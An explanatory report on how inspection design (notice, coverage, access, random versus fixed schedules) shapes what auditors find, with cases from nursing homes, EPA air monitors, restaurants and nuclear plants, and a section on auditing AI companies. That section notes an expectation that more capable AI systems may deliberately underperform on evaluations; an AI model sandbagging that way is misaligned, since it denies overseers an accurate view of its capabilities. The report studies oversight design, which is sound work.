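# How inspection design affects what auditors find, from factories and nuclear plants to AI companies

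## What an inspection can detect

An inspection is an examination of a firm's premises, records, systems or staff by someone from outside the unit being examined. Governments inspect restaurants, nursing homes, factories and nuclear plants. Accountants examine company books, states check one another's weapons under arms control treaties, and outside evaluators have begun to inspect companies that build AI models. Inspectors come on certain dates, rarely see everything a firm does, and usually depend on the firm for documents and explanations.

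When an auditor reports no violations, the reader may have learned a great deal or nothing, depending on how likely the auditor was to find a violation if there was one. The finding would be worded the same either way. The likelihood of finding a violation depends mostly on choices made before the visit.

An *audit* is an inspection that ends in a stated judgement about whether something meets a standard or matches a claim, for instance whether a factory's emissions are within the legal limit. *Notice* is what the firm knows beforehand about when an inspection will come and what it will cover. *Coverage* is the share of sites, files, chips, models or time that the inspection examines, and *access* is what the inspector may see, query, copy and ask within that share. An inspector who visits every warehouse but may only look in from the doorway has full coverage and poor access. *Detection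 probability* is the chance that an inspection finds a violation that exists. It depends on notice, coverage and access, and on the inspector's skill and willingness to report bad news.

The right design for an inspection also depends on its purpose. A regulator may want to find violations so that firms fix them, deter firms from committing them, or assure outsiders (customers, investors, a rival government) that the rules are being followed. An inspector who wants to find as many violations as possible goes to the site with the bad reputation, but the result can't be generalized to other sites. A random sample is better for assurance, even though some visits go to sites that turn out to be fine. Deterrence depends on what the firm expected months before the inspection, so a programme that finds no violations may have deterred them all or had no effect.

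At an AI company there are three main things to inspect: compute, models and safety practice. Compute means the specialised chips that train and run AI models, and the processing done on them. An inspector might count all the chips or a sample of them, or check how much processing went into one model. Model evaluations measure what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold. Safety practice covers the rest of the organisation, including who decides on a release, how the company protects a model from theft, and whether staff follow its policies. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use a similar division (digital systems, computing hardware, governance practices) and argue that tests of a model in isolation can mislead, because risk comes from the way all of these interact. They also expect more capable systems to be more likely to underperform on purpose.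 A model evaluation would then understate what the system can do, much as a kitchen inspection announced in advance can miss the kitchen's usual problems.

### Random samples and chosen ones

Take a firm with 100 files, of which 5 are bad. An auditor draws 20 at random and recognises a bad file whenever she opens one. She misses all the bad files only if her 20 happen to come entirely from the 95 good ones. With N files, D of them bad, and a sample of n, the chance of finding at least one bad file is

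1 − C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Here the fraction comes to 0.32, so she finds something about 68% of the time. To reach 95% she would have to open 45 files. If only one file is bad, a sample of 20 finds it just 20% of the time, and 95% confidence takes 95 files. Rare violations are expensive to find, which is awkward when a single one can do serious harm.

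The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every bad file she opens. If poor access, such as being given summaries instead of originals, causes her to miss half of them, her chance of reporting at least one drops from 68% to about 41%, even though coverage is unchanged.

If a reader thought before the audit that the firm was equally likely to be clean or to have five bad files, a clean report from the careful auditor should raise their confidence that it is clean from 50% to about 76%. If the auditor recognises only half of the bad files she opens, the figure is 63%. A clean report is therefore evidence that the firm is clean, but much weaker evidence than the phrase "no violations" suggests.

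Now let the firm pick the 20 files. The formula no longer applies, because it relies on every possible set of 20 being equally likely. A firm that knows which files are bad, and would like to keep them out of sight, has 95 good ones to hand over. The chance of detection is zero. It would still be zero if the auditor asked for 95 files, so coverage of 95% can leave the reader exactly where she started. (A firm that doesn't know which of its files are bad can't do this reliably, and an honest one won't. But the reader usually can't tell which kind of firm she is dealing with.)

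A less obvious problem arises when the auditor draws at random from a list that the firm prepared. If the firm leaves three of the five bad files off the list, a random sample of 20 from the remaining 97 has only a 37% chance of including at least one of the other two. So the auditor needs an independent way to establish how many files exist before the random draw is worth much. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" that separate weak audits from strong ones by this kind of dependence on the company. At the lower levels, auditors rely more heavily on information from the company, and only at the highest can they rule out material deception. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues put the best existing practice at the lowest level and judged the top two not yet feasible.

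Advance notice lets a firm prepare for an inspection, so the inspector may not see its usual conditions. A restaurant, for example, can clean its kitchen just before the visit. Makofske (2018), in *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance*, found that food inspections in Los Angeles County detected 7.75% more violations when they came as a surprise.

### When inspection deters

Finding violations after the fact is often second best. The usual way to think about prevention goes back to Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968. He assumed that people commit an offence if they expect to do better from it than from other uses of their time and resources. For an inspected firm, this means that inspection deters a violation when

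p × d × f ≥ g

where p is the probability that an inspection takes place, d the probability that it detects the violation, f the penalty and g what the firm gains by violating. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, write the same condition with a single probability. Splitting it in two is useful here because different people may control the halves: a legislature's budget may settle how often inspectors come, while the firm has a lot of influence over what they find.

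For example, if a violation is worth 2 to the firm, the penalty is 10, and an inspection catches a violation half the time (d = 0.5), the inspector has to visit in at least four periods out of ten (p = 0.4) to deter the firm. If notice gives the firm time to tidy up and d falls to 0.25, the required inspection rate doubles to 0.8. An inspector who keeps visiting at the old rate of 0.4 imposes an expected penalty of only 1 against a gain of 2, so the firm violates. If d fell below 0.2, even an inspection in every period would not deter the firm.

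Raising the penalty f to 20 lets the inspector go back to a rate of 0.4 despite the notice. Becker's analysis supports higher fines, since they cost little to impose and inspectors cost money. But this approach has limits, several of which Polinsky and Shavell discuss. No fine can exceed what the violator owns. They also note that heavier sanctions may lead people to put more effort into avoiding detection, which would lower d and cancel part of the gain. Becker also reported that people with judicial experience commonly believe the probability of conviction affects offending more than the size of the punishment does. In the condition above, the two are interchangeable, at least for a firm that cares only about averages.

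### The inspection game

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed inspection rate. In practice, inspectors respond to what they expect firms to do, and firms respond to inspectors. Game theorists have studied this interaction since the arms control debates of the 1960s. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys applications from disarmament to accounting and environmental surveillance.

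*Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) sets out the simplest version. The firm chooses whether to violate, and the inspector chooses whether to visit without seeing the firm's choice. The inspector bears a cost for visiting and earns a reward for catching a violation. In the paper's game a visit always uncovers a violation, but the table below keeps the detection probability of one half from the previous example. It also keeps that example's other numbers and adds a visiting cost of 1 and a reward of 10. Each cell gives the firm's average payoff, then the inspector's.

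| | Inspector visits | Inspector stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Firm violates | −3, 4 | 2, 0 |
| Firm complies | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

No cell is stable. If the firm violates, the inspector wants to visit. If she visits, the firm wants to comply; if it complies, she would rather save the cost of the trip; and once she stays away, the firm wants to violate again. The only equilibrium has both sides randomising, each at the rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by switching. The inspector visits with probability g / (d × f), which is 0.4. The firm violates with probability equal to the visiting cost divided by d times the reward, which is 0.2. (The 0.4 is the same number as before: the inspector ends up exactly on the edge of deterrence.)

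Doubling the penalty to 20 cuts the inspection rate from 0.4 to 0.2 but doesn't change the violation rate. The firm's violation rate has to keep the inspector indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting, and the fine isn't part of her payoffs. With the higher fine, she needs fewer visits to keep the firm indifferent between complying and violating. Tsebelis (1990) drew this conclusion for crime and policing, and argued that it holds under a wide variety of conditions.

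Advance notice does more harm in this game than in the simple deterrence condition. If it lowers d to 0.25, the inspection rate rises to 0.8 and the violation rate doubles to 0.4. Violations increase because each visit is less likely to detect one, so the inspector needs a higher violation rate for visits to be worthwhile. A higher penalty would reduce the inspection rate but leave the violation rate at 0.4.

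The result depends on several assumptions. Both sides know each other's payoffs and calculate correctly. The inspector cannot commit to a schedule in advance. The firm would comply if it were certain to be caught, and a likely catch is worth more to the inspector than the cost of the visit. She loses nothing from an undetected violation, and her reward does not depend on the size of the fine. The last assumption can easily fail. If the inspector's agency keeps the fines, doubling the penalty also doubles her reward, and the violation rate falls by half, to 0.1. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016), a working paper on tax evasion, calls Tsebelis's result misleading, partly on the ground that the payoffs are not independent.

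Laboratory evidence also counts against the strong form of the claim. Rauhut and Junker had 196 people play the game for money at the University of Leipzig, half of them able to steal from one another and half acting as inspectors. A theft earned 5 points, and the punishment was either 6 or 25. Theory predicted that the harsher punishment would cut inspections from 83% to 20% and leave thefts at 50%. Inspections fell less than predicted, and thefts fell too. The punishment had a stronger effect on theft than on inspections. *Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) also found that fines deterred non-compliance in an experiment, but standard theory predicts this for the version of the game it used, which is another sign of how much the answer depends on the payoffs. Inspectors do still tend to inspect less when penalties rise, as the claim predicts, so a plan that relies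 only on larger fines needs to allow for that.

*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses an inspector who has a limited number of visits to spread over a longer period. If she can publicly bind herself to a randomised schedule, the other side obeys the rules for as long as visits remain, even though she would have followed the same schedule without the commitment. In the example above, a binding promise to visit 41% of the time would mean that violators lose on average, and the violation rate would fall from 20% to zero. A higher penalty also becomes useful again, because a fine of 20 lowers the visit rate she has to promise to 21%.

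Violations hurt von Stengel's inspector, so she gains from preventing them. But the inspector in the table gains only by catching violations, and a commitment that deterred them would leave her paying for visits that never find anything. She wouldn't make that commitment voluntarily, so somebody else, such as a legislature or the other party to a treaty, would have to set the inspection rate for her.

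### Why a count of violations is ambiguous

Most of the evidence about inspections consists of counts of violations per visit, plant or year. A count depends on both how many violations exist and what share of them inspectors find. Inspectors who find half of a firm's 20 violations record 10, and so do inspectors who find a tenth of 100. A low count alone therefore doesn't show whether the firm's conduct was good or the inspection was weak.

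The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspects American reactors through four regional offices. *Nuclear Power* (2013), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies for Congress, compared the low-risk findings that each office recorded from 2000 to 2012. The office with the fewest reactors recorded the most low-risk findings.

| NRC region | Reactors | Low-risk findings per reactor | Findings per 1,000 inspection hours | Average years in operation | Share of reactors in multi-plant fleets |
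|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (Northeast) | 26 | 96.8 | 4.5 | 33.9 | 62% |
| II (Southeast) | 33 | 57.1 | 3.5 | 33.4 | 94% |
| III (Midwest) | 24 | 131.2 | 6.2 | 34.2 | 71% |
| IV (West) | 21 | 153.6 | 8.1 | 28.3 | 24% |

NRC officials offered several explanations for why the almost threefold gap in findings between western reactors (Region IV) and southeastern ones (Region II) might be at least partly genuine, but most fit poorly when GAO checked them against the data. Longer inspections would produce more findings, but Region IV also had the most findings per hour of inspection. Older reactors might have more problems, but Region IV's were the youngest. Ownership held up best as an explanation, because companies with several plants can apply a lesson from one to all the others, and Region II had the most reactors in such fleets while Region IV had the fewest. It still fit imperfectly, since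 Region III had a larger share of reactors in fleets than Region I but recorded more findings.

The rival explanation is that the inspectors differed. NRC staff, including some of Region IV's own resident inspectors, told GAO that Region IV pursued low-risk findings more aggressively. Offices could also combine several issues into one finding or split them into many. The regions differed much less in their counts of serious findings, which seems to support this explanation, since inspectors presumably have less room to ignore a serious problem. GAO did not claim to have settled the matter, and recommended that the NRC analyse the causes, which the agency had not done comprehensively.

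Statistical modelling can help a little. Feinstein (1989), in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, used data from more than a thousand NRC inspections to build models that allow for missed violations and for differences in how much inspectors detect. But the missed violations still have to be inferred from the recorded ones. Evidence from outside the original inspection is better, and there are a few ways to get it.

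Random assignment can help show how inspection design affects what auditors find. If a lottery decides which firms get which auditor, or which firms get a warning before the visit, the two groups are alike on average at the start. A later difference in the number of problems found must then come from the inspection design, not from which firms the inspectors happened to visit. That difference may still combine changes in what inspectors detect with changes in how firms behave, because firms that expect a tougher inspection may behave better.

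A back-check is a second, independent measurement that tests whether the first auditor reported truthfully. If the auditor records a clean reading and a second team measures a dirty one at the same place soon afterwards, a clean site can no longer explain the auditor's low count. Back-checks can also be used to estimate how much both teams missed. Say one inspector finds 10 violations, a second finds 8, and 4 appear on both lists. The first inspector caught half of the second one's 8, which suggests that her 10 are about half of the total. The total would then be around 20, and since the two inspectors found 14 between them, about 6 appear on neither list. This works only if the two inspectors miss things independently. If the firm has hidden some violations from both, the estimate will be too low.

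Sometimes a bankruptcy, an accident or a leak later reveals the truth, and anyone can compare it with what the auditors reported at the time. This is the most convincing check on a clean report, but it is also the slowest, and it covers only the violations that eventually come to light.

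## Nursing homes and predictable inspection dates

American nursing homes are unusual among firms in leaving a detailed record of how they behave when no inspector is around. They must report their staffing for every day of the year, and almost all their patients are enrolled in Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, which records when each patient dies. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026) used these records in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* to study what homes do in the months between inspections.

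State agencies inspect nursing homes under federal rules, which require an unannounced visit to each home at least once every 15 months, and about once a year on average. A team of up to five inspectors stays for about five days, interviews residents and staff, and writes up an average of 5.5 deficiencies. The home must correct them, and the inspectors may return to check, almost always within 20 weeks. The findings go on a public website and count heavily toward the home's star rating.

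Nursing home staff don't know the date of their next inspection, but they can make a good guess. About 74% of inspections come between 40 and 60 weeks after the previous one. Economists use the term *hazard rate* for the probability that an inspector comes in a given week, given that she hasn't come yet. This rate is low for the first 35 weeks and then climbs steeply. The time since the last inspection is also a good predictor of the next one for restaurants in New York, American mines and drug factories.

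### What homes do between visits

Gandhi and colleagues combined several measures into one index of effort. Most of the measures came from payroll records for 2017 to 2019, such as nursing hours per resident and weekend staffing. They added the share of residents whom the home did not physically restrain and the share not on antipsychotic drugs, which can serve as a chemical restraint. To measure health, they used Medicare data from 2013 to 2019 to check whether each patient was still alive four weeks later. They compared each home with itself at week 30 of its inspection cycle, so permanent differences between homes don't affect the results.

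Effort jumps during the inspection and stays somewhat high while the inspectors might still return. It then drops, stays low through the middle of the cycle, and rises again as the next inspection approaches. Survival follows the same U shape. An increase in effort of one standard deviation is associated with 5.4% lower mortality, or about 0.2 percentage points over four weeks. Effort varies by much less than one standard deviation over a cycle, so the added risk to each patient is slight, but it affects many patients. Short-stay patients, who are often recovering from a hospital stay, account for nearly all of the effect.

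Homes might instead have admitted healthier patients when an inspection was due. Gandhi and colleagues tested this by predicting each patient's survival from information recorded before admission, and predicted survival barely changed over the inspection cycle. They also checked whether homes were tipped off about inspection dates. The public data give only the date on which an inspection ended, and staffing seems to rise just before that date. But when they obtained the start dates through a freedom of information request, they found that the rise began on the first day of the inspection, so homes were responding to the general risk of a visit rather than to a leaked date.

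This timing also affects what inspectors find. In the model that Gandhi and colleagues fitted to the data, an inspection result depends on recent effort, with about 94% of the weight on the last two weeks. A home that made little effort all spring but recovered in the autumn will look fine in November. The rise in effort over a typical cycle cuts the chance of a citation for any given deficiency by about 19% on average. Inspectors therefore tend to arrive when homes are near their best, and their reports list fewer problems than they would have six months earlier.

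### What other schedules might do

Gandhi and colleagues then used the model to simulate other schedules. Under the unpredictable schedule, every home faces the same chance of inspection every week, however recently inspectors last came. Under the fixed schedule, inspectors come exactly every 53 weeks. The table shows lives saved compared with no inspections. The last column shows how well the regulator knows each home's current quality, from 0% with no inspections to 100% with perfect knowledge.

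| Schedule | Number of inspections | Lives saved per year | Regulator's information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current pattern | Current | 886 | 56.3% |
| Unpredictable | Current | 978 | 54.8% |
| Fixed date | Current | 771 | 56.3% |
| Current pattern | 25% more | 1,112 | 58.9% |
| Unpredictable | 25% more | 1,225 | 56.8% |

Making the dates unpredictable saves 92 more lives a year, about as many as 10% more inspections would. (The estimate was 12% in the November 2025 version by Gandhi and colleagues.) This works because homes increase their effort more when the weekly chance of an inspection rises from zero to 2% than when it rises from 8% to 10%, so the same total risk produces more effort when it is spread evenly over the year.

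The loss of information is larger than it looks, because a regulator who knew only each home's long-run average quality would already score 46.7%. Current inspections add less than 10 points of up-to-date knowledge, and the unpredictable schedule loses 1.5 of them, or about a sixth.

These results come from simulations, not a trial, and they assume that homes would understand the new schedule and adjust to it. Two comparisons give more direct evidence that fits the simulations, though neither is a randomised experiment. Homes reduce their effort more slowly after a visit in states where the gaps between inspections vary more. Staffing also drops as soon as the last return visit is over, which suggests that the possibility of a return had been keeping staffing up.

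### Air monitors on a published calendar

Nursing homes have to guess when an inspector will come, but polluters regulated under the Clean Air Act can look up when many air monitors will run. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses monitors on the ground to judge whether each county meets national limits on particulate pollution. Many of these draw air through a filter that has to be collected and sent to a laboratory. Running one every day costs about $41,000 a year, compared with $21,000 for running it one day in six, so the EPA lets many sites use the one-in-six schedule. It publishes each year's sampling dates in advance.

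*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou 2021) used a NASA satellite to measure pollution on the other five days. The satellite passes over at about 10:30 each morning and estimates fine particles in the air from how they scatter and absorb sunlight. Zou compared monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 sites from 2001 to 2013. Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, which is roughly the difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap was more than 7% in counties where the previous month's pollution had exceeded the annual limit.

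It's hard to think of a natural process that follows a six-day cycle, and several checks suggest that the monitoring calendar explains the gap in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days. Zou found no gap around sites that measure every day, or around monitors that follow the same six-day calendar but track pollutants without a legal limit. When the EPA retired a site that measured every sixth day, the gap there closed, mainly because pollution rose on the days that used to be monitored. This suggests that polluters had been cutting emissions on monitored days rather than moving them to the days in between.

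It is less clear who was cutting back. The satellite measures the column of air over a 10-kilometre square, so it can't identify individual factories. Local governments had access to recent readings and had a motive, because the EPA penalises counties that exceed the limits. On monitored days, they were about 10% more likely to issue public air-quality warnings, which ask residents to drive less and save energy. That comes to roughly 100 of the 6,232 warnings in Zou's data. Large gaps were also more common in counties with a lot of wood product manufacturing, which usually has spare capacity and can presumably reschedule production more easily than a coal plant that runs around the clock.

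### Why random dates can be cheaper

*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) analyses a firm whose quality can be high or low. Effort makes high quality more likely, but quality also changes by chance. A regulator inspects from time to time and publishes the result, and the firm earns more when the public thinks its quality is high. Effort today therefore pays off only if the quality it produces lasts until the next inspection, so the firm has little reason to spend money on effort when that inspection is far away.

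The firm keeps working as long as, at every moment,

E[e^(−(r + λ)T)] ≥ q

where E means the expected value, T is the time until the next inspection, r is the rate at which the firm discounts future income, λ is the rate at which quality changes, and q is the cost of effort relative to its benefit. The left-hand side is close to 1 when an inspection is imminent and falls towards 0 as it recedes.

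Suppose r + λ is 1 per year and q is 0.5. With fixed dates, the firm is most tempted to slack right after an inspection, when the next one is furthest away. To keep it working even then, the regulator has to inspect every 0.69 years, or 1.44 times a year. The left-hand side then rises to nearly 1 just before each visit, twice what is needed. With random dates and a constant hazard rate, the left-hand side never changes, and an average of one inspection a year keeps it at 0.5. The regulator gets the same effort with 31% fewer inspections. If she inspected once a year on a fixed date, the firm would slack for about the first 16 weeks of each cycle.

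Random inspection dates are worse than regular ones for keeping information current. With one random inspection a year on average, about 5% of the gaps between inspections are shorter than 19 days, which leaves the regulator little new to learn, and another 5% are longer than three years. A regulator who mainly wants information should inspect only once she has become uncertain about the firm, which leads to regular reviews.

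If the regulator cares about both, the best policy may combine fixed and random inspection dates. Each firm gets a quiet period after an inspection. When it ends, the regulator inspects some firms immediately, and the rest face a constant hazard rate of inspection from then on. In the example, with a three-month quiet period, she has to inspect 28% of firms when it ends. The average rises only from 1 to about 1.04 inspections a year, so the policy keeps most of the saving from random dates.

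The model makes some strong assumptions. Each inspection reveals the firm's current quality perfectly and costs the same whenever it happens. The regulator wants full effort at all times and can commit to her schedule, which matters for the reasons shown by the inspection game in the previous section. The firm's income is proportional to its reputation, and there are no fines. Varas and colleagues expect that direct financial incentives would reduce the firm's temptation to slack, which would favour fixed dates.

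### Breakdowns and breakthroughs

The advantage of random dates also depends on how long evidence lasts. If slacking leaves a permanent trace that any inspection will find, and the inspector ends the project on finding it, a firm that slacks right after one visit cannot repair the damage before the next. Fixed and random dates can then work equally well, unless the project might end on its own before the inspector arrives.

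In a simple example, a contractor maintains a machine. If she neglects it, there is a 50% chance every six months that it breaks down and ends the contract. If she looks after it, it keeps running. An inspector who comes after exactly 12 months finds 25% of neglected machines still running. If he instead tosses a coin to decide whether to come at 6 or 18 months, the figure is 31%, the average of 50% and 12.5%. The random date gives him a better chance of catching neglect before the breakdown, and he still visits the careful contractor only once.

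Suppose instead that an entrepreneur is looking for a breakthrough. If she works, she has a 50% chance of finding it every six months, and if she doesn't, she never finds it. Once she finds it, there is nothing left to inspect. An idle entrepreneur will still have no breakthrough whenever the inspector comes, so a random date doesn't help to catch her. But it raises the chance of an unnecessary visit to a hard-working one from 25% to 31%, which makes it more expensive than a fixed date.

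So random inspections suit work that prevents breakdowns, and predictable ones suit work that produces breakthroughs. The examples ignore discounting and cover a single visit, but the same reasoning applies to repeated inspections. The reasoning requires that the inspector can commit to the schedule, that everybody can see breakdowns and breakthroughs, and that there is a threat of ending the project. If inspections sometimes miss evidence, that is another reason to space them out, because a second visit soon after the first is unlikely to give a different result.

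### How well the theory fits

Nursing care is mostly maintenance, and its traces fade quickly, so both lines of reasoning favour random dates. The homes behave much as Varas and colleagues would predict, with low effort when the next inspection is far off. They adjust their effort more gradually than the firm in the model, probably because hiring and cutting staff quickly is expensive. The argument that fixed dates give the regulator more information looks weak here. In the simulation, moving from the current pattern to exact 53-week intervals added almost nothing to what the regulator knew and led to 115 more deaths a year.

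The air monitors fit this pattern less well. Cutting a factory's emissions on Monday doesn't reduce them on Tuesday, so a published calendar gives polluters almost no reason to hold back on unmonitored days. The gap in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days should therefore be large, but it averages 1.6%. Most polluters apparently can't adjust at such short notice or don't find it worthwhile, and the gap widens when a county has more to lose.

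Regular monitoring dates also produce worse information once people respond to the calendar. The EPA chose a regular cycle partly to get a representative sample, and a six-day cycle does rotate through every day of the week, but the readings are representative only if people behave the same way on unmonitored days. A secret random calendar would fix this problem, although recorded pollution might rise at first, since the unmonitored days seem to show the normal level.

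### Fixed dates with a random element

There are good reasons to keep inspections somewhat regular. State agencies are short of inspectors and have to fit routine visits around urgent complaints. Families choosing a nursing home want recent information about every home. Random timing would also treat homes unequally. If every home faced a 1 in 53 chance of inspection each week, about 29% of the gaps between inspections would exceed the legal limit of 15 months, and 14% would exceed two years. A home inspected twice in one spring might reasonably ask why its competitor had not been inspected at all. Random schedules also make agencies harder to hold accountable, because an agency that neglects a home can blame chance, whereas anyone can check whether it kept to a fixed date.

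Planning is the easiest of these to deal with. An agency responsible for 318 homes could draw six names at random every week. Each home would face the same 1 in 53 chance of a visit, the inspectors' workload would stay constant, and an outsider could check that the agency had made all six visits.

The other objections call for a minimum frequency, which the agency could keep while randomising inspections within it. Adding a 15-month limit to the weekly 1 in 53 chance would require about 40% more inspections. If the agency couldn't do more inspections, it would have to lower the weekly chance to about 0.65%, and roughly two thirds of homes would reach the deadline and know that the inspector was about to arrive. Even so, a small chance of inspection early in the cycle should help, because homes now face almost none at that stage and respond most to an increase then. The agency could also make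 random return visits shorter than a full inspection, which would let it do more of them.

Randomizing the air monitors' schedule would be easier than keeping it secret. State and local governments would need some notice because somebody has to install and collect the filters, and Zou's evidence suggests that these governments may be among those gaming the current schedule. More frequent monitoring may be the better remedy. Around sites that ran every third day, the gap between monitored and unmonitored days was below 0.3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero, though Zou still found a response at those far from any daily monitor. Continuous monitors would leave no unmonitored days.

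## Restaurant inspections with and without notice

Nursing homes adjust their staffing over months, but a cook can wipe down a counter or throw out a tray of lukewarm chicken in the minutes before an inspector walks in. Health departments inspect restaurants often and publish the results. They have also varied how much notice they give, whom they send and whether anyone enters the building, so researchers can measure how each choice affects the number of violations reported.

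### Kitchens that share a building

Los Angeles County doesn't announce its food inspections, but kitchens sometimes learn of them in advance. A hotel, supermarket or food court may contain several separate kitchens, and an inspector often inspects more than one of them on the same day. The first kitchen gets no warning, but the others may hear that she is in the building and have time to prepare. On days when she inspects only one kitchen there, it gets no warning.

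Makofske used this difference to estimate the effect of surprise. He compared each of 1,913 kitchens with itself, as Gandhi and colleagues did with nursing homes, using kitchens inspected on both kinds of day between October 2015 and March 2018. On days with several inspections in the building, inspectors found an average of 3.59 violations in a kitchen. When the kitchen's inspection was the only one in the building that day, they found 7.75% more violations and 16.27% more major critical violations, the most serious class in the county's code. Major critical violations are rare, so the 16.27% increase amounts to one more in about every 36 inspections.

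These figures understate the effect of a warning, because the first kitchen inspected on a shared day has no warning either, and the records don't show which kitchen came first. If inspectors always visited two kitchens on a shared day, and the first had as little warning as a kitchen inspected alone, unwarned kitchens would have about 17% more recorded violations than warned ones.

The comparison would be misleading if inspectors made separate trips to kitchens that were getting worse, but the result barely changed when Makofske controlled for each kitchen's previous score. Most separate trips probably happen because the county inspects riskier food more often, so a sushi counter can be due for inspection when the shop next to it isn't.

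Inspectors may also hurry when they have several kitchens to inspect, and this is harder to rule out. *Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence* (Makofske, 2024) describes an earlier Las Vegas study by Makofske, which found that the same kitchen did worse when it was inspected first, and that the difference came from violations staff can fix quickly. A hurried inspector would presumably also miss problems that take longer to fix, so last-minute tidying is the better explanation.

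### Inspections by video

In May 2020, Maricopa County, Arizona, began inspecting kitchens in hospitals, nursing homes and similar places by video call to protect people vulnerable to COVID-19. The county had to arrange each call with the manager in advance. Most other food businesses still got unannounced in-person visits. Makofske's 2024 paper compares 619 establishments that switched to video with 13,660 that did not.

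A video call changes both notice and access, since the kitchen knows when the inspection will happen and the inspector sees less of it. To isolate the effect of notice, Makofske looked at five rules that inspectors check with a test in either format. They cover clean food-contact surfaces and the temperatures and methods for keeping food hot, keeping it cold and cooling it. On a call, the manager has to show the inspector a thermometer or a test strip, so a fridge that is too warm should come to light either way. Video inspections found 53% fewer violations of these five rules, after allowing for what inspectors were finding on site elsewhere in the same two weeks. When unannounced visits resumed, the number returned to its old level. (Some of the 53% may reflect poorer access after all, because a manager who holds the thermometer may be able to choose which dish to put it in.)

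Learning doesn't seem to explain the drop, although the county had hoped that managers would learn from taking the measurements themselves. A drop caused by learning should have appeared only after the first call and then lasted. But 94% of the drop was already present at the first call, and the whole drop disappeared when unannounced visits resumed.

Managers' choices also suggest that they had cleaned up before video inspections. Just before each inspection, a Maricopa County manager decides whether to receive a letter grade, which the county publishes. Among establishments that had sometimes agreed and sometimes refused before the pandemic, participation rose from about 60% of inspections to 77% of video inspections.

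Notice can also weaken deterrence, so kitchens commit more violations between inspections. The counts from video inspections can't show whether this happened, because inspectors also caught a smaller share of violations.

Makofske avoided this problem by looking at each kitchen's first unannounced visit after the video period. The inspector could again see everything she used to see, but the county had not announced the change, so the kitchen was probably still behaving as if the next inspection would be a video call. If she found more violations than before the pandemic, the likely reason was that the kitchen had become less careful.

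Across all the rules, video inspections found 39% fewer violations than the pre-video average, and the first in-person visit afterward found 25% more than that average. (Makofske's abstract for the April 2025 version gives 41% and 28%.) In the June 2024 version, Makofske also found that violations were close to their old level by the next unannounced visit. When he gave the mildest violations a quarter of the weight of the others, the increase at the first in-person visit was only 14.5%, which implies that about three quarters of the extra violations were mild.

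The 25% figure is less certain than the 53% figure. Some problems that inspectors couldn't see on video may have accumulated because nobody ordered the kitchen to fix them. The five testable violations also did not rise above their old level, although that estimate averages over all later visits and could hide a brief increase. However, some managers took part in grading for their last video call and then declined at the first visit in person. Their kitchens had 75% more severity-weighted violations than before the video period, so the managers seem to have known that standards had slipped.

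Kitchens with perfect records in 2018 hardly changed during the video period. The largest increases, 31% to 46%, were at kitchens that served riskier food or more vulnerable people and had done badly in at least one inspection that year. Makofske therefore suggests moving some visits from low-risk kitchens with clean records to high-risk ones with bad records. He also concludes that remote inspection is a poor substitute for unannounced visits when a firm can change its compliance between the booking and the call.

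### New inspectors and tired ones

The result of an unannounced inspection still depends on the inspector. In *A Tale of Repetition*, Jin and Lee (2014) analysed 426,831 restaurant inspections in Florida. Inspectors who were new to a restaurant reported 9.36 violations on average, 27% more than the 7.38 reported by those who had been there before. The count dropped sharply on an inspector's second visit, changed little after that, and jumped again when a new inspector took over.

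A restaurant's last result did little to predict whether it would get a new inspector, which suggests that the gap doesn't arise because the state sends new inspectors to dirty restaurants. The gap also remained when Jin and Lee relied on changes of inspector that followed retirements and hiring in the area, which no single restaurant could influence.

Another possibility is that restaurants win over their regular inspectors. Jin and Lee argue that they have little reason to try, since only 1.6% of regular inspections lead to a fine and a separate office sets the amount. A restaurant willing to pay a bribe would also want to do so on the first visit. These are good arguments against bribery but weaker ones against friendliness, because an inspector who has come to like the owner may overlook violations without being paid.

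Jin and Lee also tested whether restaurants cater to the inspector they expect. If the regular inspector cares about bathrooms and ignores fridges, the restaurant may do the same, and a successor who checks fridges will find a lot wrong. They estimated how strict each inspector was from her record across all restaurants, and checked whether a bigger difference in strictness between two successive inspectors produced a bigger jump in violations. An inspector who was 65% stricter than her predecessor found only 1.9% more critical violations than she would have if the restaurant had expected her. They found no such increase for the other kinds of violation.

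After these adjustments, a new inspector still reported 13% to 18% more violations than one making her second visit. Jin and Lee attribute this to attention, with a newcomer checking everything and a returning inspector concentrating on the places where she found problems last time. They didn't observe attention directly, but inferred its role from the difference that other explanations didn't account for. Another of their Florida studies, which Makofske cites, is consistent with this. When inspectors received handheld devices that reminded them of possible violations, the number they detected immediately rose by 11%.

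Rotating inspectors would more often send a restaurant someone who had not inspected it before. In Jin and Lee's simulation, assigning inspectors at random within each district raised the share of such visits from 27% to over 80% and the number of violations found by 11% to 18%, depending on the type of violation. But inspectors would have to travel further, so each could do fewer inspections. Making every inspector as strict as the strictest one would uncover at least 12 times as many additional violations as rotation would, but that figure is a better measure of how much inspectors differ than of what training could achieve.

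Ibáñez and Toffel (2020), in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, found that inspectors cite more violations after visiting a place with poor or worsening compliance, and become more lenient as the day goes on. According to The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants*, a working-paper version of the study estimated that inspectors might cite 9.9% more violations if the daily schedule had no effect. In the Florida data, each inspection an inspector has already done that day is similarly associated with about 0.24 fewer violations at the next one, or 3% of the average.

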